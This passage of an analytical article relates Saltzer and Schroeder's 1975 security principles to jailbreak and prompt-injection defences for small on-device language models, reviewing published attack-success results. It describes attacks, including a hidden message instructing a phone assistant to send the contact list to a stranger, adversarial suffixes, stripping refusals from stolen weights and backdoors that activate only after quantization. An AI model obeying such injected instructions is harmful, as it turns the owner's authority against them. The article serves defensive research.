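# Saltzer and Schroeder's secure design principles and jailbreak resistance in small language models

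## The 1975 principles, small language models and jailbreaks

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's design principles are eight rules for building the parts of a computer system that control who may read, change or use its information. Their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives a reason for each rule, and security textbooks still draw on the list. A small language model is a text-generating program with up to about 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or an embedded device. Its developer usually wants it to decline some requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and tries to make it do so through training, filters and written instructions. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model produce the forbidden content anyway. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and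 colleagues (2025) tried twelve attack methods on 59 small models and found that such models resist jailbreaks poorly.

Research on agents, which are language models that plan and then call on other software to act, has brought the two subjects together. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) argues that people who deploy agents should apply the 1975 principles to them, and several later papers do so. But Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about memory registers, file permissions and passwords, while the safeguard in a small model may be a sentence of English or a behavior the model learned in training. A principle that suits file permissions may not suit these safeguards, depending on the reason behind the principle.

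### Many users of one computer

When the tutorial appeared, a computer was commonly an expensive machine that many people used at the same time, with different rights over what it held. Smith (2012) traces the list of principles to Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders put much effort into security. Saltzer drew five principles from Multics in 1974, and his tutorial with Schroeder expanded on them a year later.

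The tutorial gives the example of an airline, where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to a manager of the right rank. The computer has to enforce these differences among people who all have good reason to use it, and an intruder may well be one of them.

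Saltzer and Schroeder use "security" for every technique that controls who may use or modify a computer or its information, including a lock on the machine-room door. "Protection" covers only the techniques that control running programs' access to stored information. An object is a body of information that needs the same protection throughout, like the diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. A principal is the entity accountable for what a running program does, which is often the user. But one person may act as two principals to keep valuable files out of reach during unrelated work, and a committee may form a principal that no member can use alone. To authorise is to grant a principal access to an object, and a principal's authority is the sum of what it may do under such grants.

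Saltzer and Schroeder picture the protection mechanism as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard checks authority by comparing something it holds with something the requester presents. It may look for the requester's name on a list, as a shop clerk does with credit customers, or accept a ticket, as a lock accepts a key. The system must also protect the guard's list and the link between a person and the name or ticket that the person's programs present.

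Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that their principles were not a method for building a secure system. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. In every penetration exercise on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had obtained information they had no right to. Lacking a method, Saltzer and Schroeder based the principles on experience and claimed only that following them tends to make flaws fewer and less serious.

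### The eight principles and their reasons

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use will not reveal mistakes that allow improper access, because ordinary users do not attempt it. Someone has to find these mistakes by inspecting the software line by line, which is feasible only if the software is small.

The principle of fail-safe defaults bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody has access until a rule grants it. In a large system, the designers will have thought too little about some objects, and refusing access to those by default is safer. Mistakes are also easier to notice when access requires permission, because they tend to shut out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed.

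Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the primary underpinning of the protection system because it forces designers to consider the whole system, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also gives reason to doubt any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed.

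Under open design, a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then study the design without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder add that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock instead of one, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

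Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interaction among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that more than one user shares and all users depend on. Anything shared could leak information from one user to another. It also has to satisfy every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying one. So, given the choice, a designer should put a new function in a library that each user can replace or ignore, rather than in the supervisor program that serves everybody.

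Psychological acceptability means that the human interface should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The mechanism should also match their own idea of what they want to protect, because they will make mistakes if they have to translate that idea into a very different language of settings.

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further principles from analysts of physical security and thought that both applied only imperfectly to computers. One is work factor, which compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, four-letter passwords. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal might give up, while one with a machine that tries a million a second needs less than half a second to try them all. Work factor is hard to calculate for most protection mechanisms because systematic trial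 does not defeat them. An attacker instead waits for a hardware fault or looks for a programming error, and no one can reliably say how long either will take.

The other is compromise recording, the idea that reliably recording a breach can sometimes take the place of preventing it. For example, if a flimsy filing cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, a thief can still get the papers but has to wreck the cabinet, so the owner finds out. A computer break-in usually leaves no such damage, and a clever intruder can erase the traces, including the record.

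Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should either deal with the trouble or establish that it is unimportant. Pointing out a violation is therefore not enough to condemn a design; one must also show that the harm the principle is meant to prevent can actually occur.

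### What became of them

Smith judged that by 2012 five of the eight principles were thriving: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Least common mechanism was thriving more by accident than by intention, because computers had become so cheap that users who distrusted each other no longer had to share one. The other three principles had dropped out of ordinary practice. There was no market for simplicity, because companies sell new versions by adding features. Designers had put cost ahead of psychological acceptability, as with passwords. Smith called complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each made part of the decision about an incoming email and none had enough information to make all of it. The two doubtful principles had done well. Compromise recording, now called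 event logging, had become essential, and designers used work-factor reasoning to set the length of keys and passwords.

In *Security Design Principles*, a longer and harsher version of the review, Smith concludes that only a handful of the original principles have lasted and suggests that such lists may belong in the classroom more than the workplace.

Recent literature on agents has partly reversed this verdict. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent as a hybrid of a language model and ordinary software, so the agent inherits the problems that the classical principles were meant to address. The paper includes complete mediation and least privilege among its three basic principles. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) maps four of the 1975 principles onto agents, including complete mediation and economy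 of mechanism, which Smith had counted as abandoned.

Both papers discuss a reference monitor, a component that checks every request against a policy and that the program it controls can't bypass or alter. It should also be small enough to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the idea to distinguish two kinds of failure. An administrator who writes an overly permissive policy violates least privilege, while a programmer whose bug lets a request past the monitor unchecked violates complete mediation, even if the policy is good.

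Complete mediation should look feasible again for language models on phones. Smith's complaint was that the decision about an email was spread over several machines. A language model on a phone can only emit text, which ordinary software has to turn into an action, so that software is a natural place for a guard.

### Small language models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to compute which word fragment is likely to come next in a text. The model writes by repeating this step. In training, developers adjust the weights over a large amount of text until the predictions are good.

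The size limit for a "small" language model is a matter of convention. *Less Is More* (2026), a report on building a small model into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues put it at 5 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts a model as small if it runs on consumer or mobile devices. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Consumer Inference Systems*, requires the model and the working memory it needs for a text of about 8,000 tokens to fit together in 8 gigabytes. The firm runs its tests on phones with 12 gigabytes of memory. A limit of about 7 billion parameters fits these definitions well enough if the developer has compressed the model.

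The compression, called quantization, stores each weight at lower numerical precision. Weights commonly take 16 bits each, and at that size a 7-billion-parameter model fills 14 gigabytes, more than the whole memory of those phones. At 4 bits per weight, the same model shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes, but each weight can take only 16 values, which the software scales for each small group of weights. The rounding slightly changes every weight, including those involved in refusing. Developers can reduce this effect by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model adjusts to it. Apple (2025) did this for the model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its phones, and went as low as 2 bits per weight.

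A larger on-device model that Apple introduced in 2026 only partly fits the definition. It stores its 20 billion parameters in the device's flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion into working memory at a time. The full model is not small, but the part used for any one request is. The same release includes a new, conventional 3-billion-parameter model.

People accept a weaker model because it runs on their own device. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the typical case as private data such as messages, which a model on the phone can process without sending anything to a remote server. The service provider also saves the cost of the server. Such models have begun to carry out actions as well as write text. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, describes a small version of Google's Gemma 4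 that controls smart-home equipment and carries out spoken commands on a Pixel phone with no internet connection.

Small models are weak in more than general knowledge. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, advises against using the 3-billion-parameter model for arithmetic, for writing code or as a source of facts. *Less Is More* adds that small models can fail when an app needs output in a fixed format, which matters once a model issues commands. A model may cut the answer off in the middle, translate the field names into another language, or follow the format perfectly but fill in the wrong values.

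### Instructions, refusals and guards

A developer can tell a model how to behave through a system prompt, which is text that the developer writes and the software places before anything the user types. Apple calls these prompts "instructions" and demonstrates them with an instruction to write scary stories suitable for teenagers, after which a request for a poem about bagels produces a spooky one. Apple trains the model to give instructions priority over what the user types and recommends using them to improve safety, but concedes that the method is "not bulletproof". It also tells developers never to put a user's words, or any other untrusted text, into the instructions. A system prompt is one kind of prompt-level defence, a safeguard that filters, alters or adds to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

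Refusal training changes the model's weights. After general training on text, developers train the model on examples of good conduct, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals. They may then have people or another model compare pairs of answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Wang and colleagues also describe adversarial training, which uses jailbreak attempts paired with safe replies. All of these methods produce refusal behaviour, a tendency to decline that is stronger for some phrasings than for others. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry.

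A guard model is a separate trained program that judges inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. Apple supplies one with its on-device model and runs it on both inputs and outputs, so it can still block a harmful answer if a cleverly worded request gets past the input check. A thread on Apple's developer forum, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, shows that the guard is distinct from the model's own refusal behaviour. Developers had complained of false refusals, the blocking of harmless requests. Apple's side replied that they could turn the guardrails off for work such as summarising news articles, but cautioned that the model might still refuse.

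The surrounding system is the ordinary software that controls what data the model receives, which tools it can call and what appears on the screen. It is the part that most resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about.

### A phone assistant

A phone assistant could run on a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits comfortably on the phone. It could summarise the owner's messages, draft replies, read the contact list and send messages. Such an assistant would not be unusual, since its model is the size of Apple's and the Pixel assistant already takes commands offline.

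Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The surrounding system fetches them, puts the system prompt in front, adds the owner's request, and gives the model everything as a single text. The model then writes either a summary or a request in a fixed format to use a tool, for example to send a specific reply to a specific contact. If it writes a tool request, the surrounding system reads it and carries it out.

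In Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 terms, the objects are the message threads, the contact list and the phone's ability to send messages. The owner is the principal with authority over them. The people who wrote the messages have no authority on this phone, but the model receives their words in the same text as the owner's, and nothing in that text reliably marks them as having less authority.

### Who attacks whom

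That last fact makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a message or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. People often group prompt injections with jailbreaks because both work through wording. But in a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's rules, and any harm falls on whoever the forbidden content affects, while in a prompt injection an outsider attacks the user.

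Jailbreaks and prompt injection need different remedies. Suppose a stranger's message to the phone assistant contains an instruction to send the contact list to an unknown number. The instruction is wrong because it came from a stranger; the owner might ask for the same thing on another day. Learning to refuse requests about explosives does not prepare a model for this case. A confirmation button on the send function would help a great deal, but it would not stop an owner from getting the model to explain explosives. Against prompt injection, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls for limits on what an agent may access and defences that keep instructions separate from data. An attacker can also combine the two attacks by adding jailbreak wording to a message to make its hidden instruction more effective.

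Three attackers with very different capabilities can threaten the phone assistant. The phone's owner can type anything and try again as often as they like. An app's interface may not restrict them much. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) notes that any script on Apple's current desktop system can call the built-in model with a short command. It is also likely that nobody is monitoring what the owner does. A company that runs a model on its servers can trace the requests it receives, but Wang and colleagues point out that misuse of an offline model is far harder to track.

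An attacker can write a message, email or web page that the model reads without ever touching the phone. This attacker usually cannot see what the assistant did with the text and gets few attempts. But the attack costs almost nothing to send to many phones, and it uses the owner's authority over messages, contacts and sending.

An attacker who has copied a model's weights has what researchers call white-box access. They can inspect every parameter and calculate how each change in the input shifts the output, whereas an ordinary user, with black-box access, sees only the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights of an openly published model, and all 59 models in Wang and colleagues' study were of that kind. A company may keep its weights private, but an on-device model is still stored on every device that runs it. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, and Simon complied by studying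 the model only from outside, but a thief would not feel bound by the licence. Once the weights are on a separate machine, the attacker can run them without the system prompt, the guard model or the surrounding system, and can retrain the model not to refuse. The copy contains whatever the model learnt in training, but none of the device owner's messages or contacts. The attacker can also use it to test attacks, unobserved, on the same weights that run on other people's phones.

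## What prompt-level defences achieve on small models

An app developer who builds on someone else's model can seldom retrain it, because that takes data, computing power and access to the weights. A prompt-level defence needs none of these. Most published tests of such defences on small models involve the phone's owner typing a harmful request, and few involve a stranger hiding instructions in a message.

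### Detecting, altering and reminding

A detector reads the input before the model does and blocks it if it looks suspicious. The crudest kind searches for phrases that are common in jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues tested one that measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. Their filter passes the input to GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and records the probability p that GPT-2 gave to each token, or word fragment, in turn. For a text of N tokens,

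perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ p)

Perplexity would be 2 if GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one half, and 1,000 if it gave every token a probability of one in a thousand. Strings of random characters score higher than ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues set the filter's limit at 415.87, the highest perplexity of any plain harmful question in their test, so that all the plain questions would pass.

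The second kind of defence alters the input. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. It starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together until it has whole words or large parts of words. Retokenization skips a random 20% of these merges, so the model receives the same letters in unusual pieces. Jailbreaks that rely on an exact sequence of tokens tend to fail as a result, but ordinary requests should still work because their meaning does not depend on how the text is split.

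A reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly without changing the user's text. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, but Wang and colleagues added it to the user's input as a single sentence, because most of the models they tested had no default system prompt. An optimisation program can also learn the added text, which is then called a soft prompt. A reminder can only make the model more likely to refuse, so it depends on the refusal behaviour the model already has.

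### Small models without a defence

In the March 2025 version of their study, Wang and colleagues tested 63 models from 15 families, with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. This set differed slightly from the 59 models mentioned earlier, and they used eight attack methods instead of twelve. They asked 70 questions, five in each of 14 categories that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. A 13-billion-parameter classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

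One of the eight methods simply asks the question, with no attack. Two others produce fluent text. One puts the question into a jailbreak template shared online, and the other has a language model reword it persuasively. The remaining five are white-box attacks, in which a program uses the target model's weights to compute a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the question. The string usually looks like gibberish.

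Thirty of the 63 models (47.6%) had an average attack success rate above 40%. Twenty-four (38.1%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions when asked directly, without a jailbreak. Some of these 24, from the MobileLLaMA, TinyLlama and Dolly families, gave harmful answers less often under attack than when asked directly. Wang and colleagues read the responses and found that these models complied with almost anything, so the extra wording only distracted them from the question.

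A low success rate can therefore mean that a model refused or that it failed to follow the prompt. A high rate can also mislead, because harmful answers are not always useful. The weaker models tended to repeat themselves, and about 80% of the three-word sequences in the Dolly family's harmful answers were repeats. TinyLlama answered a question about injuring people by repeating the same obvious suggestion.

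The choice of questions also affects the measured success of jailbreaks. The 14 categories include malware and physical harm, but also legal opinions, financial advice, health consultation and political lobbying. Most models resisted questions about pornography and hate speech fairly well, but nearly all complied with those about political lobbying and government decisions. A developer may never have trained a small model to refuse to write a lobbying letter, so some of the measured "success" reflects disagreement about what a model should refuse.

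### The three defences compared

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attacks with each defence in place. Averaging their results for the individual models gives these approximate attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Retokenization | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful question | 39% | 39% | 21% | 36% |
| Persuasive rewording | 39% | 38% | 25% | 35% |
| Strongest machine-made string | 52% | 3% | 20% | 42% |

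The perplexity filter nearly eliminates the machine-made attack, because the added strings usually push the perplexity into the thousands, but it does almost nothing against fluent text. This leaves a phone exposed to the easier attack, since anyone can type a persuasive request, whereas computing an adversarial string takes the model's weights and some expertise. An attacker who knows about the filter can also mount an adaptive attack by searching for a string that reads more naturally.

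The filter's results on plain questions also show roughly how noisy these measurements are. Wang and colleagues set the limit so that the filter would never block a plain question, and they turned off random sampling, so the models' answers should not have changed. Yet the rate for one MobiLlama model fell from 64% to 57%, and several others moved by three or four points. A change of a few points on a single model is therefore little evidence that a defence had an effect.

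Retokenization is the only one of the three defences that substantially reduces the success of all three attacks. It works partly by making the models misread the question. One model, for example, took "identity theft" for "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. It would presumably also misread an innocent question about protecting oneself from identity theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it, and they report no false refusal rate for any of the defences.

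Garbling the prompt can also increase harmful answers. With retokenization, the 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM model answered 39% of the plain harmful questions, up from 23%, and StableLM-Zephyr went from 30% to 47%. These models had probably learned to refuse certain words in their usual form, and splitting the words in unusual places likely kept them from triggering a refusal while leaving enough meaning for an answer.

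Wang and colleagues report that the reminder reduced attack success by at most 10%, by which they mean percentage points. Against the strongest machine-made attack, the average success rate fell from 52% to 42%, so the reminder stopped about a fifth of the attacks that had succeeded. The effect varied widely between model families. Among those that already refused fairly well, the reminder removed between 32% and 74% of this attack's successes. For instance, the attack's success rate against one version of Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 47% to 7%. Among the families that refused poorly, the reminder usually did little, and the success rate against the larger MobileLLaMA model rose from 60% to 80%.

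The models' answers suggest why. With the reminder, an early Qwen model from Alibaba began its answer with "Sure", as the attack intended, but then warned that the request was illegal and stopped. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, promised a responsible answer and then gave the harmful one. MobileLLaMA answered as if the reminder were absent. But a reminder may not help even a model that usually refuses harmful requests. Both Llama 3.2 models, which are among the better at refusing, answered more of the plain harmful questions with the reminder than without it. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the share answered rose from 27% to 40%.

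Later tests found larger effects on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a reminder cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. But the test used only 20 prompts per model, so each reduction amounts to eight prompts. The program that scored the answers also had known defects, and nobody measured how many harmless requests the reminder made the models refuse.

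In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on Llama-2-7B, the most resistant of the seven small models in their study. With a reminder added to the prompt, an attack that nearly always worked on the undefended model succeeded only 1.5% of the time, though another still succeeded 25.5% of the time. Longer additions worked better. An instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness kept the success rates of all nine attacks below 4%, and examples of refusals kept them at or below 5%. The examples took up 805 tokens, about a tenth of the 8,000-token context window that a small model on a phone might have. A defence that made several altered copies of each prompt let up to 35% of attacks succeed and took an average of 38 seconds per prompt.

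These results fit the pattern that Wang and colleagues found across families. Llama-2 had already been trained to refuse, and an extra instruction made it apply that training to prompts that would otherwise have succeeded. Mistral-7B fits less well, since most attacks on it succeed when it is undefended, but 20 prompts are too few to be sure.

### Filters trained on harmful prompts

A perplexity filter measures only how predictable the wording is, so it cannot tell that a fluent request is harmful. A detector trained on examples can respond to the subject of a request. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, a small guard model that runs on the phone and sees only the user's prompt. If the guard classifies the prompt as one that the language model should answer, the app passes it on. Otherwise, the app blocks it.

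To train the filter, Nakka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to write prompts about 61 kinds of harm. For each kind, they requested 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not, which produced 2,440 examples. Of the seven classifier designs they tried, the best was a version of ELECTRA with about 15 million parameters. It classified 97.75% of the test examples correctly, and its false positive and false negative rates were each between 1% and 3%.

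They then tested the filter with seven quantized models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, using two sets of harmful instructions, one of 50 and one of 120. They submitted each instruction plainly and with two kinds of jailbreak. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of even the plain instructions. The filter stopped every attempt that used one of the jailbreaks and, on average, removed at least 87% of the unsafe answers. If a model gives unsafe answers 80% of the time, a reduction of 87% leaves about 10%.

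The filter also adds little delay, averaging about 135 milliseconds per prompt across three phones, though an occasional prompt took almost half a second on a Pixel 8. When Nakka and colleagues compared it with larger guard models that run on servers, only Google's ShieldGemma recognised more of the harmful prompts, by about four percentage points.

However, every prompt in these attack tests was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only evidence on false refusals comes from the filter's own data set, where GPT-4o wrote both the training and test prompts, and a phone's owner will phrase requests differently. Someone who uses the assistant dozens of times a day would also notice an error rate of 2% or 3%. Because the filter checks only the prompt, it cannot catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt, which a pipeline with several checks might catch.

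The defence that Mia and colleagues propose also uses a trained classifier, but it reads the language model's internal activations instead of the prompt's text. Activations are the numbers that a model computes while producing its output. The model processes the prompt once, and the classifier examines the activations for the last token at one chosen layer. If they resemble those of earlier attacks, the software returns a refusal before the model generates any text. Otherwise the model continues from the work it has already done, so the check adds almost no computation.

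On Llama-2-7B, eight of the nine attacks failed completely against this defence and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. But the data Mia and colleagues collected to analyse activations included examples of all nine kinds of attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would handle a new kind. They leave adaptive attacks to future work. They ran their experiments on data-centre processors, so their time of 0.43 seconds per prompt does not apply to a phone. An app developer can use the method only if the software that runs the model gives access to its activations.

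### Quantization and refusals

Nakka and colleagues present their filter as a remedy for the damage that quantization does to a model's safety, but they did not test the same models at full precision, so their experiment does not show that quantization caused any damage. Phi-2 and RedPajama may have answered harmful questions on the phone because they had never learned to refuse them.

The rounding also changes the weights involved in refusing, which is a reason to expect some damage. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, random noise and hardware faults among the ordinary disturbances that may weaken a model's safety behaviour without any attacker. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also states that quantization usually makes a model less safe and worse at following instructions, but that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more. More refusals are not clearly a gain, since some could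 be refusals of harmless requests.

*Silent Alarm* and Nakka and colleagues both rely on a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, but for different findings. Nakka and colleagues cite it for weaker resistance to attacks and more toxic output at low precision. *Silent Alarm* cites it for the finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Both findings can hold if most of the harm comes from going below 4 bits. The phone assistant, with its 4-bit weights, might then lose little. Apple's 2-bit model would be in the more dangerous range, but Apple simulated the rounding during training, and these studies do not show how much refusal behaviour that preserves.

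Quantization also gives an attacker a way to hide malicious behaviour in a model. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously once quantized, so testing only the full-precision version would reveal nothing wrong. Nakka and colleagues imagine an attacker publishing such a model for people to download to their phones. A separate filter has an advantage over a reminder here because it does not depend on the refusal behaviour of the attacker's model.

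### Tests on newer models

Many of these models are now old. Wang and colleagues tested models released between March 2023, when the first Dolly appeared, and early 2025. Mia and colleagues tested their defence in 2026 on Llama-2, Vicuna and the first Mistral models, which date from 2023. Several of the families with the worst results were early or experimental releases that a phone maker would be unlikely to choose today. The 47.6% figure therefore describes the small models available up to early 2025 and is a poor estimate for the assistants now on phones.

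*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) covers ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including models from two newer families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Both date from 2025, and Google has since released Gemma 4, which the Pixel assistant uses.

The researchers first tested the models on 94 hostile prompts with no defence. They call these prompt injections, but they gave them to the models directly, as a user would, so most were closer to jailbreaks. The smaller Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, failed on 71% of them, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed on 63%. Six models, including the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, failed on none.

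Some of those perfect scores are doubtful. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B often returned nothing, and Jaiswal and colleagues counted these empty responses as safe. They attribute them to safety mechanisms inside the models, but a fault in the test software would look the same. Other researchers found Mistral 7B easy to attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports that 62% of attacks on it succeeded, and Mia and colleagues report 68%.

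The models ranked differently on a second set of 73 longer jailbreaks. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which had not failed on any of the first prompts, gave harmful answers to 36 of the 52 that it finished processing. The smaller Qwen3 model's failure rate fell from 71% to 15%, with 8 failures among 55 finished prompts. The small Gemma 3 failed on 49 of 53. The larger Qwen3 model finished none of the prompts, so its score of zero failures doesn't measure its safety.

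Jaiswal and colleagues then tested six of the models with five lightweight defences and 74 new prompts. These prompts were longer and more elaborate than the earlier ones, so the results can be used to compare the defences with each other but not with the undefended models. A filter for suspicious words and patterns did worst, with 42% of attacks succeeding on the larger Llama 3.2. A stricter system prompt stopped nearly all attacks on the smallest Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, but 39% still succeeded on the larger Llama. Comparing each prompt with a database of known attacks let 25% to 30% of attacks succeed on the larger models. Another defence had the model write several answers and chose among them by majority verdict, which took three to five times as much computation.

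The best results came from what Jaiswal and colleagues call self-defence, in which a second model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the question and the main model's answer and decides whether the user may see it. Attack success fell to zero on two of the models and to about 9.5% on the smaller Llama, though the check can roughly double the time and computation for each request. Because the check is external to the main model, the experiment is better evidence for checking answers than for trusting the model that wrote them. Jaiswal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model's intrinsic refusal is more robust than external filtering.

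### Does a smaller model resist less?

Mia and colleagues conclude that small models are more vulnerable than large ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found that size explained little. Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters and three of 13 or 14 billion. On average, the attacks succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller models and 45% on the larger ones.

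Much of that gap comes from the choice of models. Only three of the seven small ones have a larger relative in the test, and the other four were all among the easiest to attack. Comparing just the three matched pairs reduces the gap from 18 points to about 8:

| Family in Mia and colleagues' test | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion) | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Qwen1.5 (7 and 14 billion) | 58.9% | 38.4% |
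| Vicuna (7 and 13 billion) | 55.3% | 63.9% |

The larger model resisted better in two families and worse in the third. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a similar tendency among seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With so few models, a correlation that strong could still arise by chance (p = 0.12).

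Wang and colleagues compared models of up to 7 billion parameters, a range in which greater size can make a model either more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. A larger model may be better at recognising a harmful request, but it is also better at understanding and following a complicated jailbreak. In the SmolLM family, average attack success rose from 40% at 135 million parameters to 67% at 1.7 billion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest versions were too poor at following instructions to be useful to an attacker. In the first Gemma family, average attack success fell from 35% at 2 billion parameters to 27% at 7 billion.

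Training made a larger difference among models of the same size. In the last stage of training, the developers of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM trained one version only on examples of good answers and another also on comparisons between better and worse answers. Average attack success was 29% on the first and 54% on the second. Such comparisons can teach a model to refuse, but the result depends on which answers they favour. Wang and colleagues saw models trained this way begin with a refusal and then comply. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 also raised the share of plain harmful questions it answered, from 26% to 51%.

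The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters may help somewhat when the training is similar, but models that fit on a phone differ enough in training to hide the effect of size.

Even for a single model, the attack success rate depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest machine-made attack succeeded on 67% of questions against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, while Mia and colleagues recorded 0% for the same attack on the same model. Wang and colleagues computed the attack strings from the weights of each model they attacked. Mia and colleagues took at least some of their attack prompts from a public collection, and strings computed for another model may not work on Qwen1.5. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that, across seven models, changing a model's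 operating state could substantially raise or lower the success rate of the same attack. The developer of the phone assistant would therefore have to test the exact model at 4 bits, with its real system prompt and real messages, to know how often it refuses.

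## Whether a model's refusal is an access decision

Measured refusal rates vary so much from test to test that a developer might prefer to rely on rules of design. The 1975 principles are rules of that kind, but a sceptic could argue that they have no bearing on refusals:

1. The principles govern mechanisms that decide whether an identified party may reach a defined object.
2. A refusal depends on what a text means, whoever asks for it.
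3. "Harmful" has no exact specification, so no mechanism can check for it as a guard checks for a name on a list.
4. Therefore, the principles do not apply to refusals.

Each of the sceptic's premises is at least partly true. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a principle applies only to the kind of mechanism it was designed for.

### Parties and objects

Premise 1 fits Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of authorisation, but their examples include rules more complex than a list of names. A file's owner might allow access only on weekdays between nine and four, reveal only the average of the figures in it, or require two users to agree before anyone changes it. To enforce such a rule, the owner encloses the data in a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can access the data and that outsiders can call only at fixed entry points. The owner can then control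 access with any rule that can be written as an algorithm.

An access rule can even depend on the content of the information it protects. For instance, the owner of a salary file might let a reader see every salary under $15,000. Saltzer and Schroeder mention this content-based protection but expressly leave it out of their tutorial. They warn that people may be able to infer information they cannot read directly. Under the salary rule, a reader who knows that a colleague is in the file but cannot see the colleague's salary learns that it is at least $15,000.

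Saltzer and Schroeder left content-based protection out of their tutorial, but that does not show that their principles fail there. Their example does give the sceptic some support, because it is far more exact than a rule against harmful text. The salary rule compares two numbers, and any two programmers would implement it in the same way.

### Holding back an answer

The premise that a refusal depends on what is requested, not on who requests it, is wrong about prompt injection, where the decision depends on who gave the instruction. The premise is more plausible for jailbreaks, because the developer's rule against giving bomb-making instructions applies to everyone. But a rule that denies everyone is still an access rule, with an empty list of authorised principals.

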